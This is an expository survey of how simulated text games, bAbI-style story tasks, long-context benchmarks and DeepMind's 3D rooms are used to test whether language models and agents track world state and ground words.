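# Simulated 3D worlds and text games as tests of whether language models understand the state of a world

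## The basic ideas: world state, observation and grounding

A language model is a program that learns patterns from text and uses them to continue a passage, answer a question or choose an action. It is hard to tell from ordinary text whether the model keeps track of the situation the words describe or only of which words tend to follow which, because a novel or news story comes with no complete record of what was true in each scene. Researchers have therefore put language learners into small simulated worlds with a few rooms, some objects and perhaps some characters. In a text game, the learner reads short descriptions and types commands. In a 3D world, it receives written instructions and images, as if through a camera. In both cases, the simulation keeps an exact record of where everything is, so a researcher can check whatever the learner reads or writes against that record.

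### A room with a closed box

Take a text game with one room, a closed box in the room and a key in the box. The program that runs the game is a *simulator*: it holds a small artificial world and computes what each action does to it. The complete record of what is true in that world at one moment is the *world state*. Here four facts will do:

- at(player, room)
- at(box, room)
- closed(box)
- in(key, box)

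The notation follows *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018), which introduced Microsoft Research's generator of text games. The paper's example is a kitchen with an apple in the fridge.

The player never sees this list. The screen shows something like "You are in a small room. There is a closed box here." That text is the *observation*, the part of the world state that the simulator shows the player. It includes the first three facts but not the fourth. The text would be the same whether the box held a key, a sandwich or nothing. *Partial observability* means that observations leave out some of the world state, so the player has to remember and infer. The player's *belief state* is what the player can conclude from the observations so far, including what is still unknown. Here it is "a room, a closed box, contents unknown".

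Now the player types "open box". In the simulator, only one fact changes: open(box) replaces closed(box). The key stays where it was. The screen then shows an open box with a key inside, so the belief state changes in two places. A learner that confused changing a fact with revealing one that was already true might learn that opening boxes produces keys.

Suppose the player then takes the key, closes the box and looks around. The screen shows the same text as at the start, although the world state is different, so the player must remember the earlier actions to know that the box is now empty. Keeping an up-to-date account of the world state, as a text describes events or a player acts, is called *state tracking*. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, split the skill into three parts: an internal model of the world,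 an understanding of what each action does to it, and a memory of its current state. Playing real games relies heavily on memory. As Côté and colleagues point out, a game may print the same word, "taken", whether the player picks up a blue key or a red apple, and the player needs to remember which it was when they later reach a locked blue chest.

### The formal frame

The mathematics for this situation is older than the research on text games. It is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought into artificial intelligence from operations research. They had in mind a robot that finds its way around an office building with unreliable wheels and unreliable eyes. The parts are these:

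- S is the set of possible world states. The four facts above make up one member of S; the same room with an empty box is another.
- A is the set of actions, such as "open box" and "take key".
- T is the transition function. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- O is the observation function. O(s′, a, o) is the probability that the agent receives observation o after action a has led to state s′.
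- R is the reward function. R(s, a) is the number the agent earns for taking action a in state s, for instance 1 for picking up the key and 0 for anything else.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. If the agent received s at every step, it could act well without memory, and the problem would be an ordinary Markov decision process. TextWorld lets an experimenter print more of the state, up to all of it. This helps diagnose failures, because an agent that still fails when the screen lists every fact has some problem other than forgetting.

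In this frame the belief state becomes a probability distribution b over S, with b(s) the probability that the world is in state s. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum updates the old belief to account for the effects of the action. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the player thinks a box is equally likely to hold a key or be empty. After the player opens the box, the two possible states are an open box with a key and an open box without one, each still with probability one half. The text "inside is a key" has probability 1 if there is a key and 0 if there is none, so the products are one half and zero, and after the division the player is certain that there is a key. If the player had typed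 "look" instead, the text would have been the same with or without a key, so the belief would not have changed.

An agent can become more certain of its position even when its observations look uninformative. Kaelbling and colleagues use a row of four squares in which the third is the goal and the other three look alike. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that runs into the end of the row stays put. The agent starts out believing it is equally likely to be in square one, two or four. After it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent becomes more certain because it knows which moves it has tried and how moves work.

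A correctly computed belief state contains everything that past actions and observations can reveal about the current state of the world, so it is the right standard for judging a language learner. A model that correctly answers "a key" before anyone has opened the box still fails by this standard, because it had no grounds for that answer. Computing the belief state exactly is impractical in all but very small games, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rooms and objects. A learner therefore has to approximate it, and the quality of the approximation has to be measured by experiment.

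### Grounding, and two ways to train

*Grounding* is the link between words and the things, properties or actions they refer to. *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (Hermann, Hill and colleagues, DeepMind, 2017) argues that an agent that takes instructions from people must relate language both to the world and to its own actions. It also cites the philosopher W. V. Quine's point that a new word has limitless possible referents. A learner that encounters the word "striped" in front of a pink striped ladder must work out that it refers to the pattern rather than the colour, the ladder or the act of climbing. Text games offer a more limited kind of grounding because they present the world in words. The learner can connect "key" with what keys do when someone types a command, but not with how they look. Côté and colleagues see this as an advantage for some purposes, because an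 agent can learn that doors lead to other rooms without first learning to turn a knob.

Most language models start from *text-only training*. The model processes a very large amount of writing and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training then adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the word that came next gets a higher probability. After "she opened the box and took out the", a trained model gives "key" or "ring" a higher probability than "piano". Training uses no information from outside the text, such as what was actually in a box. If the model forms some account of the world state, it does so because that account helps predict words. Some researchers argue that text alone cannot teach meaning. Rezaee and colleagues are more cautious, and list the text-only objective as one possible cause of failures in state tracking, along with the design of the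 transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models.

*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error. The learner, or agent, acts and receives rewards, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the aim is to find a policy that maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nobody shows the agent the right action, so if the reward is 1 for picking up the key, an untrained agent types commands more or less at random until it happens on "open box" and then "take key". Both commands then become more likely in that situation, even though "open box" earned no reward. Much of the difficulty is in working out which earlier actions led to a reward. Côté and colleagues say that a typical text game gives about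 one positive reward every 10 to 20 steps, even to a player on the best route.

### Three uses of the recorded state

A simulator stores the world state at every moment, and a researcher can use that record to check a model's answers, to compute rewards or to take measurements. Experiments with simulated worlds differ mainly in which of these uses they involve, and this affects what a good result means.

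When the state is used as an answer key, the simulator runs for a few steps, prints the text, generates a question such as "What is in the box?" and reads the answer from the state. The model trains on thousands of these question-answer pairs, which take almost no effort to produce and contain no mistakes. However, the program's questions follow patterns, and a model may learn them. If the last object in the story is usually the right answer, a model can score well by always naming it. This is a *shortcut*, a way to score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure.

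Reward gives an agent much less information about the world state. In a word-learning experiment by Hermann and colleagues, the agent stood in a room with two objects, read a single word, and earned 1 for selecting the object that fitted the word and −1 for selecting the other. The simulator used the state to compute the reward, but the reward showed the agent only whether its choice was right. TextWorld can also give rewards before the game ends. It keeps a list of commands that would win from the current state, rewards a command that shortens the list and penalises one that lengthens it. An agent trained this way has reason to track only what affects its reward, so its success is little evidence that it tracks the rest of the world state.

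When the world state is used for measurement, it serves only to mark the model's answers and plays no part in training. Rezaee and colleagues wrote simulators for three toy tasks, ran 50 episodes of ten changes each, and scored the models' answers after every change. In one task, three people stand in a line and swap places, and the model has to say whether one of them is now to the left or the right of another. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was right 95% of the time before any swap but only 54% of the time after a single one, barely better than guessing. The later GPT-4o stayed at 90% or above throughout. GPT-3.5 clearly understood the question, since it could answer when nothing had moved, but it could not update its answer after a swap. The researchers could locate this failure because they had the correct state for every step, not just for the end. Both models are now old, and the method is of more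 lasting value than the scores.

### SHRDLU

The first famous program of this kind was SHRDLU, which Winograd (1971) described in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*. The work became widely known through its publication in 1972. SHRDLU did no statistical learning. It held typed conversations in English about a table of toy blocks, pyramids and a box, which a simulated robot hand moved on a display screen. It stored the scene as a list of facts, much like the one for the room with the box, giving each object's type, colour, size, position and support. When the hand moved something, the program replaced the old facts about support with new ones. It also kept a timed log of past events, so it could report which pyramid it had touched before putting the green one on a cube.

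When a user told SHRDLU to grasp "the pyramid" and there were three, it replied that it did not understand which one. When the user said that five blocks had earlier been to the left of the box, it checked its records and answered that there had been only four. It could do this partly because it started with complete information about every object on the table, so it did not have to deal with partial observability.

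Winograd also wrote the grammar, the meanings of about 200 words and the rules for moving blocks by hand, as pieces of program. In the sample conversation, the user defines a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and SHRDLU then reports that there are none and builds one. Hermann and colleagues' conclusion that SHRDLU could learn no new concepts or actions is therefore slightly too strong. But it could learn "steeple" only because Winograd had already supplied "stack", "green", "cube" and "pyramid", and it could not learn the meaning of "green" from experience. SHRDLU was also less robust than the conversation suggests. In a 1991 interview, Winograd recalled working through that dialogue line by line, with only some probability that SHRDLU would answer a question outside it.

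Later researchers asked whether a program could learn what Winograd had written by hand. Such a program would start without the dictionary or the rules of the blocks world, and usually without the list of facts. It would have only observations and whatever examples, rewards or text its training supplied.

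## bAbI: questions about a simulated world of people and objects

*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced bAbI, a set of 20 tasks from Facebook AI Research that test how well a program can learn to answer questions about a simulated world. The program reads a short story about people who walk from room to room and carry things, then answers a question about it, usually in one word. A simulator generates the stories and the correct answers.

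### How the simulator writes a story

The simulator works like a text adventure game without a human player. Its world contains people, objects and locations, each with a state that includes where it is, what it carries or contains, and properties such as size and colour. A person can also be hungry, thirsty or tired, and each location has a list of adjacent locations. Characters act through ten commands, including "go", "get", "drop", "give" and "put", and constraints keep the story coherent. Characters cannot take an object that someone else is holding, drop an object they do not have, or walk to a location that is not adjacent to theirs. They choose valid actions at random unless the experimenter gives them rules, such as that hungry people look for food.

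A story begins as a string of commands. Weston and colleagues give the example "joe go playground; bob go office; joe get football". Suppose that Joe and Bob start in the kitchen and the football is in the playground.

| Command | Possible sentence | Joe | Bob | Football | What a reader can answer to "where football?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | kitchen | kitchen | playground | unknown |
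| joe go playground | Joe went to the playground. | playground | kitchen | playground | unknown |
| bob go office | Bob travelled to the office. | playground | office | playground | unknown |
| joe get football | Joe picked up the football. | playground | office | playground, with Joe | playground |

The simulator can look up the football's location at any point, and the answer is "playground" throughout. A reader can work this out only after the last sentence, from the facts that Joe is in the playground and that he could not have picked up a ball that was somewhere else. The sentence about Bob is a distraction. If Joe then walked to the office, the ball would go with him, even though the new sentence would not mention it.

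A simple grammar turns the commands into English. It replaces "get" with "picked up", "got", "grabbed" or "took", and in some tasks it replaces a name with a pronoun. The full vocabulary is about 150 words, and a task typically has four people, six locations and three objects.

### Twenty skills

Weston and colleagues modelled the tasks on software tests, each of which checks one thing as simply as possible. Tasks 1 to 3 ask where someone or something is or was, and the answer depends on one, two or three sentences. Tasks 4 and 5 depend on who did what to whom, or on word order, as in the difference between "What is north of the bedroom?" and "What is the bedroom north of?" Then come yes/no questions, counting, lists, negation and uncertainty (6 to 10), pronouns and joint subjects (11 to 13), expressions of time (14), deduction and induction (15 and 16), positions and sizes (17 and 18), routes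 (19) and motives (20). Some samples, slightly reworded:

- *Two supporting facts.* John, who is in the playground, picks up the football. Bob goes to the kitchen. Where is the football? Playground.
- *Indefinite knowledge.* John is either in the classroom or the playground. Is he in the classroom? Maybe.
- *Induction.* Lily is a swan and she is white. Greg is a swan too. What colour is Greg? White.
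- *Path finding.* The kitchen is north of the hallway, and the den is east of it. How do you get from the den to the kitchen? West, then north.
- *Motivation.* John is hungry and goes to the kitchen. Why did he go there? Hungry.

The indefinite-knowledge task is unusual because it tests for a belief state. John is in only one of two places, but the story doesn't specify which, so the correct answer is "maybe."

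Much of the variety comes from the questions and wording rather than the events. *What's my model inside of?* (2024) analyses 12 of the tasks and finds only three kinds of event: moving, giving, and picking up or dropping. The amount of irrelevant text varies more. An average story has 6 sentences in task 1 and about 52 in task 3, where only three matter.

Each training question comes with its answer and a list of the sentences that support it. A *weakly supervised* learner uses only the answers, while a *strongly supervised* learner also uses the lists, but only during training. In the football story, both would learn that the answer is "playground", but only the strongly supervised learner would learn that the sentence about Bob is irrelevant. Weston and colleagues treated strong supervision as an upper bound on performance and said it is rarely realistic.

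The bAbI tasks also come in Hindi and in a scrambled English that people cannot read. A program that learns everything from the examples should do about equally well on all three versions, while one that relies on an English parser or dictionary should do worse on the scrambled text. This control is more relevant now than it was in 2015, because modern language models have already been trained on a great deal of text about kitchens and hungry people. Their scores on the English version reflect that knowledge as well as their ability to follow the story.

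### The first results, and how later models closed the gap

Weston and colleagues gave each method 1,000 training questions per task and set the pass mark at 95%, which they called arbitrary. The N-gram classifier predicts an answer from short word sequences in the sentences that share a word with the question. The LSTM is a neural network that reads the story in order and carries forward a running summary. Both used weak supervision. The other methods used strong supervision. One was a pipeline of hand-built features and existing language tools, which had themselves been through training on other labelled text. The original memory network stores every sentence, finds the one that best matches the question, and then finds a second that best matches the question and the first sentence together. The extended version can make more than two such lookups, takes account of word order and has a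 more flexible way of scoring matches. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows on nine of the tasks:

| Task | N-gram | LSTM | Pipeline | Original memory network | Extended memory network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supporting fact | 36 | 50 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Two supporting facts | 2 | 20 | 74 | 100 | 100 |
| Three supporting facts | 7 | 20 | 17 | 20 | 100 |
| Yes/no questions | 49 | 48 | 99 | 47 | 100 |
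| Counting | 52 | 49 | 69 | 68 | 85 |
| Indefinite knowledge | 45 | 44 | 99 | 59 | 98 |
| Positions | 46 | 51 | 61 | 54 | 65 |
| Path finding | 0 | 8 | 49 | 0 | 36 |
| Motivations | 76 | 91 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Mean of all 20 tasks | 34 | 49 | 79 | 75 | 93 |

The LSTM scored 20% on questions that need two supporting facts, which is close to guessing among the six locations. Several failures came from the design of the model. The original memory network made only two lookups, so it could not chain three facts, and allowing more lookups raised its score on three-fact questions from 20% to 100%. The extended network still failed four tasks. It failed the tasks on positions and path finding even with 10,000 examples, and Weston and colleagues concluded that these tasks need a general search procedure.

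Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, trained a network without the lists of relevant sentences. The network turns each sentence i into two vectors, mᵢ for matching and cᵢ for content, and turns the question into a vector u. It gives each sentence a weight pᵢ = softmax(u · mᵢ), so that the weights add up to 1, and then computes o = Σ pᵢcᵢ, an average of the content vectors in which the best-matching sentences count most. It adds o to u to get a new query and repeats the process, usually for three rounds in total, before it picks an answer. In one story, John takes the milk and later moves to the hallway. When asked where the milk was, the network put 88% of its weight on the sentence about taking the milk in the first round, all of it on that sentence in the second, and all of it on the sentence about the hallway in the third. With 1,000 examples per task,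 its mean error was about 12%, compared with 51% for the LSTM and 6.7% for the strongly supervised memory network. With 10,000 examples, a larger version reached 4.2%, close to the strongly supervised network's 3.2%.

*Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (Henaff, Weston and colleagues, 2016) introduced a network that tracks the state of the world as it reads, instead of storing the whole story and searching it once the question arrives. The network has a fixed number of memory slots, each with a key wⱼ that can stand for a person or object and a content hⱼ that can record, say, a location. For each new sentence s, a gate gⱼ = σ(s · hⱼ + s · wⱼ) determines how much slot j changes, where σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. After "Mary picked up the ball", the ball's slot can record that Mary has it. When "Mary went to the garden" arrives, the term s · hⱼ can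 open the gate for the ball's slot because its content now includes Mary, even though the sentence does not mention the ball.

Henaff and colleagues' model was the first to pass all 20 tasks, with a mean error of 0.5% when trained on 10,000 examples per task. They trained it ten times on each task and kept the run that did best on separate validation questions. With 1,000 examples per task, it failed 15 tasks and did worse than the end-to-end network.

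They also examined the slots in a version of the network with one slot for each entity. After a twelve-sentence story, the slots for all four people and both objects pointed to the correct locations. The slots for the rooms contained nothing useful, probably because no question in that task asks who is in a room. So the network kept a record of only the parts of the world that the training questions covered. In a separate test, two agents moved around a 10 × 10 grid and the network had to give their final positions. After training on stories of at most 20 steps, it made no errors on 40-step stories and got 8% of its answers wrong on 80-step stories.

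### Answering without the question, or without the story

By 2018, several models had nearly perfect scores. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) checked how much of the input a model needed to reach such scores. They trained a later kind of memory network on the full tasks, on a version with the questions randomly reassigned, so that the model could learn only from the story, and on a version with the stories randomised, so that it could learn only from the question. They reported that the story alone was enough to answer more than half the questions correctly on 14 of the 20 tasks.

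| Task | Full input | Question only | Story only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supporting fact | 100% | 18% | 53% |
| Two supporting facts | 100% | 17% | 86% |
| Three supporting facts | 39% | 22% | 60% |
| Who gave what to whom | 99% | 34% | 31% |
| Counting | 94% | 48% | 85% |
| Pronouns for two people | 94% | 18% | 94% |
| Sizes | 93% | 91% | 53% |
| Motivations | 100% | 70% | 100% |

These results undermine some tasks more than others. A model can score 91% on the questions about sizes without the story, presumably because a chocolate is smaller than a suitcase in every story, so a score of 93% with the story is very weak evidence of reasoning. The giving task is a better test, since models score not much above a third when given only the story or only the question. The story-only scores are harder to interpret. A model that answers 86% of the two-fact questions correctly without seeing them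 may still be tracking an object, if most stories contain only one object worth asking about. It can avoid working out what the question refers to, but it may still have to track the state of the world.

Weston and colleagues had already said that a learner that solves all 20 tasks is not necessarily close to full reasoning. They called the tasks prerequisites, because a system that fails one will probably also fail real tasks that need the same kind of reasoning. This is a fair defence of the tasks as a minimum standard, even if they have shortcuts, because shortcuts make tasks easier to pass. But the designers also wanted success or failure on a task to be unequivocal evidence about a system's capabilities. Kaushik and Lipton's results show that success on several tasks is not unequivocal evidence. Failure also needs careful interpretation, because the entity network failed 15 tasks with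 1,000 training examples and none with 10,000.

### Where Sally thinks the milk is

In almost all the bAbI tasks, the correct answer is what is true in the simulated world. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018) wrote bAbI-style stories in which a character can be mistaken about that world. They adapted the Sally-Anne experiment, which psychologists use to test whether a child understands that other people can have false beliefs.

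Anne and Sally are in the kitchen, and the milk is in the fridge. In the true-belief story, Anne moves the milk to the pantry while Sally is there. In the false-belief story, Sally leaves before Anne moves it. The third story continues the false-belief story. Anne leaves, and Sally comes back and sees the milk in the pantry, because all containers in this world are transparent. Anne does not know that Sally has seen it.

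All three stories end with the milk in the pantry, so a model that tracks only the milk cannot distinguish them. The answer to "Where will Sally look for the milk?" is the pantry in the first and third stories and the fridge in the second. The answer to "Where does Anne think that Sally searches for the milk?" is the pantry in the first story and the fridge in the other two. Two control questions are about where the milk was at the beginning and where it really is.

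Nematzadeh and colleagues tested four networks, including the end-to-end and entity networks. With one episode per story, the best version of each scored 100%. When stories contained several episodes, as in bAbI, accuracy fell to between 82% and 94%, below their 95% pass mark. All four failed the question about where the milk was at the beginning. The entity network scored about 75% on it, which makes sense for a design that overwrites old locations with new ones. Adding irrelevant sentences at test time lowered the best network's accuracy from 94% to 77%.

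When the researchers cut the end-to-end network's memory from 50 sentences to 10, its accuracy on the hardest false-belief question rose from 5.1% to 97.5%. Ten sentences hold at most two episodes, so a large part of the difficulty was finding the right episode, which complicates the conclusion that these networks cannot handle beliefs. But the perfect scores on single episodes are weak evidence of reasoning about beliefs, since a network could learn to answer "fridge" whenever Sally leaves before the move and does not return.

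*Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019) responded to this weakness with a new set of stories called ToMi. ToMi adds distracting sentences and varies the order of events, so a story's structure reveals less about the answer. The program that generates the stories tracks every character's beliefs, which gives researchers an exact record of those beliefs as well as of the world. It discards stories until it has equal numbers of the three kinds. The sentences still come from templates, though, and Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that ToMi had similar weaknesses.

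### Hiding the facts in a long book

Short bAbI stories no longer separate good models from better ones, but the same stories become harder when the relevant sentences are far apart. *BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) scatters the sentences of bAbI stories through the text of old books, so experimenters can make the combined text as long as they like. The released versions contain up to 10 million tokens (words or parts of words).

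The researchers tested 34 language models that had not been trained on the tasks, and some struggled even without added book text. Without it, the median accuracy was 99% with one supporting fact, 64% with two and 38% with three. With book text added, most models could reliably find a single fact only in inputs of up to about 4,000 tokens, while the best, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, managed 64,000. With two facts, no model stayed above 85% once any book text was added. Popular models made effective use of only 10–20% of the text they could accept.

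Letting the model search for relevant sentences first did not solve the problem. A search for "Where is the milk?" may find the sentence where Mary picks up the milk, but it will probably miss the one where she walks to the hallway, because that sentence doesn't mention milk. On questions that require two or three facts, this method did worse than random guessing. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that three models did better on 200 short BABILong examples with the full text than with search results, though the margins of error overlap.

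Models with specialised training can solve the tasks even in very long texts. Kuratov and colleagues trained small networks that read a text in segments and carry a compact memory from one segment to the next. One version, trained on texts of 16,000 tokens, could answer single-fact questions in texts of 50 million. *Titans* (2025) reports that a small model with a different kind of memory beat GPT-4, and *ATLAS* (2025) reports more than 80% accuracy at 10 million tokens, a length at which the Titans model's accuracy drops. All these models trained on bAbI's own sentence patterns, which are very different from the prose of a novel. Their scores are good evidence that a memory can preserve a fact across a very long text, but much weaker evidence that the models could follow a story in ordinary language.

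An explicit record of the state can also make up for a weak model. *ASCENT* (2026) gave small language models an external store for the state of the story and tested them on counting and list questions in texts of 8,000 tokens. With eight slots in the store, accuracy rose by 98 percentage points for a model with 135 million parameters and by 91 for one with 1.7 billion. The method used a fixed procedure to turn the stored state into an answer, so the gain came from the record rather than from how it was read.

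BABILong is now of little use for ranking general-purpose models. The entry for *BABILong* in AIMS, a Stanford database with answers from 83 models, marks it as saturated, meaning that scores are too near the top to tell the best models apart. Comparisons between lengths also need care, because the released versions do not all contain the same questions (*Voltic*, 2026). Researchers still use the format to check whether a system can draw on distant text. In November 2026, *Millie 2* (2026) applied it to a 177-billion-parameter model that runs on phones, with inputs of about 990,000 tokens. When the model had only a recent stretch of up to 16,000 tokens instead of the whole text, its word predictions strayed about nine times as far from those of its teacher, the model it imitates.

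Newer tests replace the bAbI sentences with harder material. *CorpusQA* (2026) asks questions that require analyzing a whole collection of documents. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 82% at 128,000 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80% at that length to 51% at a million. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), the model is an agent that must explore its surroundings with software tools. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96% of tasks when the description of the environment took up 8,000 tokens, but accuracy dropped quickly for all models as the environment grew. Part of the drop came from too little exploration. The agents did not increase their reading in proportion to the amount there was to find out, and those that read more tended to do better. Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested.

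## DeepMind's 3D world: learning words by finding objects

Hermann and colleagues built an experiment in which the learner has to explore to find the facts, instead of being given them as sentences as in bAbI. Their agent is placed in a simulated 3D room, receives an instruction such as "pick the pink striped ladder", and earns a reward if it walks up to the right object. At the start of training, it has not learned any words, cannot tell an object from a wall, and moves at random.

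### The room and the reward

The room is in DeepMind Lab, a research platform that DeepMind built on the engine of the shooter game Quake III Arena. For each episode, the simulator picks a layout, places objects in it, gives each one a shape, a colour and a surface pattern, and issues an instruction that fits one of them. The world state therefore has entries much like those for the closed box. They record that object 1 is a ladder, that it is pink and striped, and where it stands. When the agent touches object 1, the simulator compares these entries with the instruction and gives a reward of 1 if they match or −1 if they don't.

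The simulator never shows the agent the entries themselves. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up study in the same world, the agent receives only a colour image of 84 × 84 pixels and the instruction at each step. It responds with one of eight movements, such as "look left" or "move forward", and typically takes about 60 movements to reach an object.

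The image doesn't mark where the ladder ends and the floor begins. The rewards also make the task harder, because an agent that picks one of two objects at random gets 1 half the time and −1 the other half, which averages to 0, the same as picking nothing. Until the agent has some idea of what a word means, the reward gives it no reason to approach the objects.

### The parts of the agent

The agent is a single neural network with four modules. The vision module, a convolutional network, turns each frame into a list of numbers. The language module does the same for the instruction, and the mixing module joins the two lists. The action module is an LSTM, which takes in the joined list at every step and updates a running summary, s. The agent can store information about what it saw earlier only in s, so s has to serve as its belief state, though the design doesn't guarantee that it does so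 well.

From s the network computes two things. One is the policy π(a | s), a probability for each movement. The other is V(s), an estimate of the discounted reward still to come. This is an *actor-critic* method: the policy is the actor and V is the critic. If Rₜ = Σ γᵏrₜ₊ₖ is the discounted reward that actually followed step t, the *advantage* is

Aₜ = Rₜ − V(sₜ)

Training adjusts the network to increase Aₜ × log π(aₜ | sₜ), which makes movements more likely if they led to more reward than the critic expected. It also reduces (Rₜ − V(sₜ))², which makes the critic more accurate. Suppose V(s) is 0.2 when the agent stands between a ladder and a chair, and it then walks to the ladder and earns 1. Ignoring the discount, the advantage is 0.8, and the movements that took it there become more likely in that situation. If the ladder had been the wrong choice and the agent had earned −1, the advantage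 would have been −1.2 and the same movements would have become less likely.

Because this signal comes only at the end of an episode, Hermann and colleagues added four auxiliary objectives, which give the network something to learn from the experience it already has:

- **Next image.** The network predicts the next frame from the current frame and the chosen movement. This is next-state prediction at the level of pixels.
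- **Instruction words.** The network predicts the words of the instruction from the view alone. A room with a ladder instruction always contains a ladder, so views and words go together more often than chance.
- **Reward prediction.** The network predicts the reward that followed a stored stretch of past experience. Rewarded stretches come up more often here than they do in live play.
- **Value replay.** The critic practises its estimates on stored stretches, so it learns more from each episode.

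Learning to make these predictions changes modules that the policy also uses. Of the four, reward prediction relates most directly to word meaning, because the network can only predict the reward by determining whether the word fits the view. None of the four gives the agent information from the simulator's record beyond what the reward already implies.

### From 59 words to instructions about rooms

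In the first experiment the agent faced two objects and read one of 59 words for shapes, colours, patterns, relative sizes and relative shades. With reward alone the agent learned nothing, even after millions of episodes. It learned fastest with all four auxiliary objectives.

The paper's learning curves show the average of the best five of 16 hyperparameter settings. Hyperparameters are choices researchers fix before training, such as the size of each training adjustment. The curves therefore show what the agent could do with good settings, and a typical run would have done worse. This selection strengthens the negative result, because even the best five reward-only settings failed.

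Reward alone can teach words, though. Hill and colleagues' agent learned 56 words in a very similar room with a plain actor-critic method. Learning was slow at first, and reward prediction made it faster but was not essential. The two studies differ in their word lists and network details, and such differences can apparently determine whether an agent starts to learn from reward.

The second experiment measured how fast an agent learns new words when it already knows some. Hermann and colleagues compared an agent that had learned 20 other shape words, one that had learned only "ball" and "tv", and one that was untrained. The agent with two words learned much faster than the untrained one, which suggests that an agent spends most of its early training learning to see and move. Knowing 20 words helped further. They took this as evidence that word learning speeds up as vocabulary grows, as it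 does in children. But an agent that has learned 20 shape words has also practiced telling those shapes apart, so some of the gain may come from better vision.

The researchers also tested whether the agent could combine words in new ways. They trained it on every colour word and every shape word, and on about 90% of the possible colour-shape pairs. With learning switched off, it could also follow instructions using the remaining 10%, so it had not simply memorised a separate response to each phrase. Results for relative words were more mixed. An agent that learned "larger" and "smaller" on one set of shapes applied them almost perfectly to other shapes, but "lighter" and "darker" transferred only partly to new colours. One possible reason is that a larger object covers more of the image whatever its shape, whereas a light red and a light blue have quite different pixel values.

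The hardest instructions were to find an object in a particular room, so the agent had to explore a layout it could not see all at once. It could not learn this directly, so the researchers used a curriculum of four lessons, each with a more complex layout or more objects and words than the last. Only agents that had mastered one lesson could solve the next.

Success here shows that the agent linked words to things it saw and to routes through the building, but it is weaker evidence of state tracking. An agent could earn the same reward by wandering until the right kind of object appeared in a room of the right colour, without remembering what it had passed. Later researchers asked 3D agents questions in words, which tests more directly what an agent has kept track of.

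### What "dax" means to an agent trained on black pencils

Rewards can also be consistent with more than one meaning of a word. Psychologists have found that young children who hear a new word for an unfamiliar object tend to assume the word refers to the object's shape rather than its colour or texture. Hill and colleagues adapted the psychologists' experiment for their agent. During training, the nonsense word "dax" always referred to a black pencil, and the agent never saw black objects or pencils in any other context. In the test, the agent read "dax" and had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork.

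Both interpretations of the word had earned full reward in training, so the agent's choice shows which one it favoured. It chose by colour after training on eight colour words and no shape words, and also after training on eight of each. It developed a clear preference for shape only when the researchers trained it on 20 shape words and no colour words. They suggest that colour is easier for the network because it is directly present in the pixel values, while shape takes several layers of processing to extract. They also found that the network relied more on its early layers for colour words and more on its later layers for shape words.

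The simulator records colour and shape separately, but if a particular colour and shape always appear together in training, the agent doesn't need to distinguish them. It can get a perfect score whether it has learned that a word refers to the colour, the shape or both. Researchers can find out which only by testing the agent on objects that have one without the other.

### Why a first-person view helps

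Following the test on held-out colour-shape pairs, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) studied more generally when a network applies familiar words correctly in new combinations. *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent* used a more detailed room, built with the Unity game engine, in which the agent could pick objects up and put them down. The agent's network was simpler than the one from 2017 and had no auxiliary objectives.

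The agent learned to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. When the researchers then told it to lift the others, it succeeded almost every time. In a harder version, it learned to lift every object but to put only some of them on a bed or a tray. It then put the others in the right place with over 90% accuracy. Lifting is a modest test because the agent lifts every object in this room in much the same way. Placing an object takes finer control, since the agent has to carry it over obstacles such as the headboard and let go in the right spot.

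Negation was harder. The agent learned "find a box" and "find something that is not a box", and the researchers then tested the negative form on objects that had appeared only in positive instructions.

| Objects negated in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new objects |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

With two objects in the room, an agent choosing at random would be right 50% of the time. The agent that had practised "not" on six objects did worse than that on new ones, meaning it tended to go to the object it should have avoided. The researchers suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a name for the other five training objects. With 100 objects, a name covering all the others becomes hard to maintain, and something closer to real negation works better.

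The researchers then compared the 3D room with a flat grid that the agent saw from above. Both versions used the same instructions, and the agent practised putting with only three objects before being tested on seven others. Five agents were trained in each condition. Accuracy on the new objects was 63% in the 3D room and 40% in the grid. The earlier putting experiment used far more practice objects, which helps explain why accuracy there was much higher, at 90%. On colour-shape pairs the gap between the room and the grid was smaller, 97% against 91%, and with so few agents it could have been chance.

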